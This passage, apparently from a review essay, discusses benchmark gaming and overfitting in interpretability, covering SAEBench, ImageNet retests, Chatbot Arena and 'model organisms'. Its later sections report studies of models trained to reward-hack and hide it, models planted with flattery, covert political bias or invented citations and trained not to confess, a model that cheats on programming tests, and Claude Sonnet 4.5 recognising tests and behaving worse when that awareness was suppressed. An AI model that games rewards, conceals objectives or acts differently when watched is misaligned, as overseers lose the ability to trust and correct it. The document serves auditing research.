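None of these studies looked for a team that had tuned an SAE to SAEBench, and none found one. The closest case is the long effort to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity, which Karvonen and colleagues say guided most new designs. Those researchers were openly optimising the only convenient measure they had. The matching pursuit result shows that this measure can favour the wrong design, but not that its designers were simply trying to score well.

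The audit does show how easily this could happen by accident. A team that scored one SAE ten times on TPP and published the best result would typically report about 0.040 instead of 0.025, a gain of 60 per cent with no change to the SAE. Trying ten slightly different SAEs and keeping the best one has much the same effect, and it looks like ordinary research. Checking whether published gains arose this way would require rescoring the winning SAEs with new seeds and retraining them from new random starts.

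Such a check is feasible because Karvonen and colleagues released their code, published results for more than 200 SAEs and invited others to add tests. Chanin, who had helped to build SAEBench, reran it on a public SAE and matched eight of nine published scores to within 0.012 before criticising any of them. The probing test that did best in his audit was added after the benchmark's original publication. It is based on a critical 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that classifiers built on SAE features did worse than ordinary ones.

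## How test design can limit overfitting and gaming

Interpretability leaderboards are too new and too small to show how years of competition would affect them. Leaderboards for image classifiers and chatbots have been much more active, and researchers have since checked how meaningful some of their scores were.

### A second test set for ImageNet

By 2019 computer vision researchers had been tuning classifiers on the same ImageNet test pictures for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) investigated how much of the apparent progress was overfitting. They collected 10,000 new pictures from the same photo-sharing site and roughly the same years. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, with online workers checking the labels under the original instructions. They then ran dozens of existing classifiers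 on the new pictures.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for most classifiers, but their order hardly changed.

| Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

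Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

*S* and *S*′ are the old and new test sets, and *D* and *D*′ are the sources they came from. The first part is overfitting to the old pictures. The second arises if the new source is harder. The third is random sampling error, which is only about one percentage point for 10,000 pictures.

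To tell overfitting from harder pictures, they compared many classifiers at once. If tuning had inflated the scores, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them. The fitted line pointed the other way:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

Models that scored one point higher on the old pictures tended to score slightly more than one point higher on the new ones. For example, AlexNet trailed PNASNet by 26.4 points on the old set and 28.2 on the new. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate pictures, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels, so they attributed the drop to the new pictures being harder.

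This is good evidence that a heavily used test can still rank its entrants correctly. The evidence doesn't extend to the top few places, where the gaps are tiny and the first and fourth classifiers changed order. Small tests are also more vulnerable, as Huang and colleagues showed by steering IT scores.

The remedy is to collect fresh data periodically and fit the same line. A slope well below 1 would suggest that recent gains don't carry over to the new data. MIB's private test set and the unseen films in the Algonauts contest guard against the same problem in advance. However, fresh data will share any faults that come from the original collection method if that method is reused.

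### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A team can also gain an advantage by submitting many versions and publishing only the best. The best-documented dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models that opened in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of votes.

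In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests. They found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased versions, and that the site published a score only for the version the company released. Meta had tested 27 versions in the month before it launched Llama 4. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

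Picking the highest of several scores also picks favourable errors:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)\right] > \mathbb{E}\left[\hat\beta_k\right]$$

Here β̂ is a measured score and *N* is the number of versions. To show this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

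LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, under a policy published in March 2024. It also said that the identical copies' error margins overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is true, but it hardly answers the complaint, because a company can exploit noise by trying repeatedly.

The organisers' objection to the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues had simulated the gain and gave two inconsistent figures for it, about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 from 20. The organisers' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains that the result depended entirely on how much the simulated versions varied, which Singh and colleagues had chosen. In the organisers' own simulation, the best of 50 identical versions gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the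 gain shrank as new votes came in.

The size of the gain depends mostly on the number of votes. The error margins on the two identical copies imply a standard error of about 11 points. With that error, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 22 points too high on average. The organisers' simulation implies a standard error of roughly 5 points, in which case the best version would score about 10 points too high.

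The versions that companies test do differ, however. LMArena considers helping a company find its best model part of a benchmark's job, but the version voters like best may not be the best for other purposes. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its ranked Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on varying amounts of data from the site. With 70 per cent Arena data, its win rate on a related automated test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. LMArena objects that this test has only 500 questions and uses a language model as judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes.

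LMArena and its critics proposed remedies for different parts of the problem. LMArena promised that if a company tests more than ten versions in parallel, the site will mark its score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. This should remove most of the luck, but a version tailored to voters' tastes will keep its lead however many votes it gets. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Readers could then see how many versions a company had tried. Willison complained that the organisers' first replies ignored the incentive to cherry-pick scores.

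Publishing every attempt would be easy for an interpretability leaderboard, which has few entrants and no commercial secrets. It would also help with the noisy scores that Chanin found in SAEBench, where scoring the same SAE repeatedly can produce a higher score by chance.

### Models with a planted behaviour

Fresh data and full disclosure don't help if the score measures the wrong thing. Interpretability researchers usually lack a right answer to check against, but they can create one by training a particular behaviour into a model. They then test whether an investigator who doesn't know about the behaviour can find it. Researchers call the trained model a "model organism", after the animals that biologists study in place of people.

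In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it, and to hide that objective. They asked four human teams to find it, and three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) among other techniques. But people can't repeat the test once they know the answer, and a result from a single model is weak evidence about which tools work in general.

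In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the investigator and trained 56 models for it to examine. They planted 14 behaviours across these models, such as flattering the user, secretly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each one through either example conversations or invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by rewarding evasive answers alone or by also penalising confessions.

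The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model over a fixed amount of text and then makes ten guesses. The scoring is generous, since one correct guess counts as success. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
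| Making the model write the user's message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools don't use the model's internals. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, but they made the agent perform slightly worse on models trained with the penalty for confessing.

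SAEs gave little benefit overall, but they helped with one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. On one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent succeeded in eight of 16 runs with an SAE, up from one without, because the SAE's features pointed it towards questions about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

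In another case, the SAE found features for competitive programming in a model that cheats on programming tests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The agent also never used the plain text-completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The score therefore depends on the agent's skill as well as the tool's quality, and the tools might rank differently with a more capable agent. Anyone running a leaderboard built this way would have to retest old tools whenever they changed the agent.

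### Whether planted behaviours are realistic

A more serious objection is that a planted behaviour may leave traces that a natural one wouldn't. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

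How easily the tools found a quirk still varied widely, and the training methods ranked differently from one quirk to another. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed the relevant examples into a model's original training, which is closer to how a real model might develop unwanted behavior.

Quirks also tended to be hard to find in models trained only on the answers of another model that had the quirk. On average, activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3 per cent in these students. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data have an unnatural style that leaves a mark on the model, which the students don't inherit. They recommend testing every tool on models made in many ways and reporting how strongly each model shows its quirk.

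*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, instead of planting it, and then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, the language model Gemma misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. When the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

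The researchers then gave an AI predictor a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. They compared its accuracy with and without three tools that had worked on planted behaviours: SAEs, activation oracles, and a network that describes activations in words. None of the tools improved accuracy for predictors from any of the three companies tested.

Karvonen and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a planted quirk often appears in the activations as an out-of-place topic, while the cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, which the predictor can already see. For edits that did change the behaviour, the tool that describes activations mentioned the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

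The result doesn't prove that tools work only on planted behaviours, because the task also changed from finding an unknown habit to predicting what an edit will do. The researchers also had to exclude steering and activation patching, since a predictor that could intervene could more or less run the experiment. Some effects may also be impossible to predict.

Planting a behaviour can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car. The training had damaged the models. Their general conversation scored 85.7 per cent of the original model's level, and one gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. After Wang and colleagues retrained the models by a gentler method, those that recovered most also tended to become easier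 to read with the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words. Among 19 models from the *Lottery* suite, the lens's success had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge.

The two studies define realism differently, which is why this result seems to contradict the finding that more realistic models are harder to interpret. Szablewski and colleagues changed how a model acquired its quirk, while Wang and colleagues measured how much of its normal ability a model kept. A good test model needs to acquire its quirk realistically and keep its normal ability.

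Wang and colleagues also propose a repair, which is to average the trained weights with the original ones:

$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

A smaller *q* preserves more of the original model but weakens the planted behaviour. All of their realism measures use the original model as the standard, so moving towards it will tend to raise every score, whether or not the planted behaviour resembles a natural one. Those measures could therefore also become poor targets.

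An interpretability leaderboard would be safest if it tested tools on models made in several ways, reported results separately for each group, and included some behaviours that arose naturally and whose causes researchers have confirmed by experiment. It would then be easy to spot a tool that did well only on models trained on invented documents.

### Arguments over ranking interpretability methods

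Mueller and colleagues want shared tests because they allow direct comparison. They see it as a strength of MIB that it confirmed the value of attribution methods and challenged the usefulness of SAEs for locating known variables. Without agreed standards, a field can be unable to resolve disagreements. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite two research teams that explained how the same model performed the same algorithmic task. Both explanations looked valid, but they contradicted each other, and there was no agreed way to choose between them.

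A field risks agreeing on a standard too early. SAE developers shared a measure, reconstruction, that could favour the wrong design. Mueller and colleagues call MIB a "living benchmark" that will change as the field does. This flexibility makes a bad standard easier to correct, but every change makes old and new scores harder to compare.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind takes this history as a reason to judge methods by what people can do with them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) say they spent much of 2024 on SAEs and would have progressed faster if they had measured success on practical tasks. They learned little from better reconstruction, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable. They learned more from testing their prediction that classifiers built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to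 be mostly false.

Their main example of success is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic found no misaligned behaviour in its tests. The model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted the direction in its activations that represented awareness of being tested, it showed misaligned behaviour about 8 per cent of the time. Nobody could have predicted from a reconstruction score that the method could do this.

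*Balancing rigor and utility*, a largely sympathetic review, warns that a practical task can drift from the real goal once researchers optimise for it. Nanda and colleagues' partial safeguard is to use a task only if success on it would change their minds about progress towards the goal. But that judgement may be wrong, and it must be repeated as methods improve.

A harder problem is that people most need interpretability when they can't check the answer any other way, as Karvonen and colleagues point out. A task with a checkable answer therefore always differs somewhat from the cases that matter most. A purely practical ranking on AuditBench would also put clever prompting first. That would be sensible advice for an auditor, but it wouldn't explain how any of the models work. A commenter on the post by Nanda and colleagues objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or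 Darwin's work.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a good explanation has several virtues, including accuracy, simplicity, and success on data that nobody had when they devised it. They treat usefulness on practical tasks as one kind of this last virtue. They also give each virtue a formula where they can. For example, an explanation *E* should connect observations as well as fit each one separately:

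$$\text{co-explanation} = \log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

Suppose two explanations both assign a probability of one half to each of two events. Under the first, the events are independent, so the pair has a probability of one quarter and the explanation scores zero. Under the second, the events always occur together, so the pair has a probability of one half and the explanation scores log 2. If the events keep occurring together, the second explanation has captured a dependence that a test of single predictions would miss.

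This is a strong case against reducing a method to one number, but it leaves open what to do when the virtues conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures of simplicity alone and accept that they may rank explanations differently. A researcher could report only the virtue on which their method scores best. The formulas also apply only to explanations that assign probabilities to data, which circuit diagrams usually don't do.

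In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest that researchers report five qualities for every method, including the unfavourable results: faithfulness, completeness, stability across repeated runs, causal validity, and usefulness to people, measured by how much an explanation improves their predictions of a model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the full set may be too expensive for large studies, but it would let a user who cares about one quality rank the methods by it.

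A more basic concern is that better tests may not lead to understanding. The Transmitter's *Trading places* observes that neuroscience has adopted machine learning's emphasis on prediction, while machine learning has adopted neuroscience's tools for explanation. It warns that neither change necessarily brings understanding. For example, the drug L-DOPA relieves Parkinson's symptoms and can cause headaches, so an algorithm might predict the relief from the headaches, but curing the headaches would leave the relief unchanged. Because Brain-Score measures prediction, it can't distinguish a cause from such a side effect.

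Interventions on artificial networks should do better, but The Transmitter cites mathematical results showing that the number of experiments needed for a complete account of a circuit can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A circuit of 30 neurons has about a billion subsets to switch off. Interventions can also lead researchers to attribute a behaviour to the wrong part of a network.

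The exponential result describes the worst case. Trained networks may be easier, as Arora and colleagues' small circuit for subject-verb agreement suggests. Researchers can expose misleading interventions by running a method on a network whose workings they already know, as Mueller and colleagues did for MIB.
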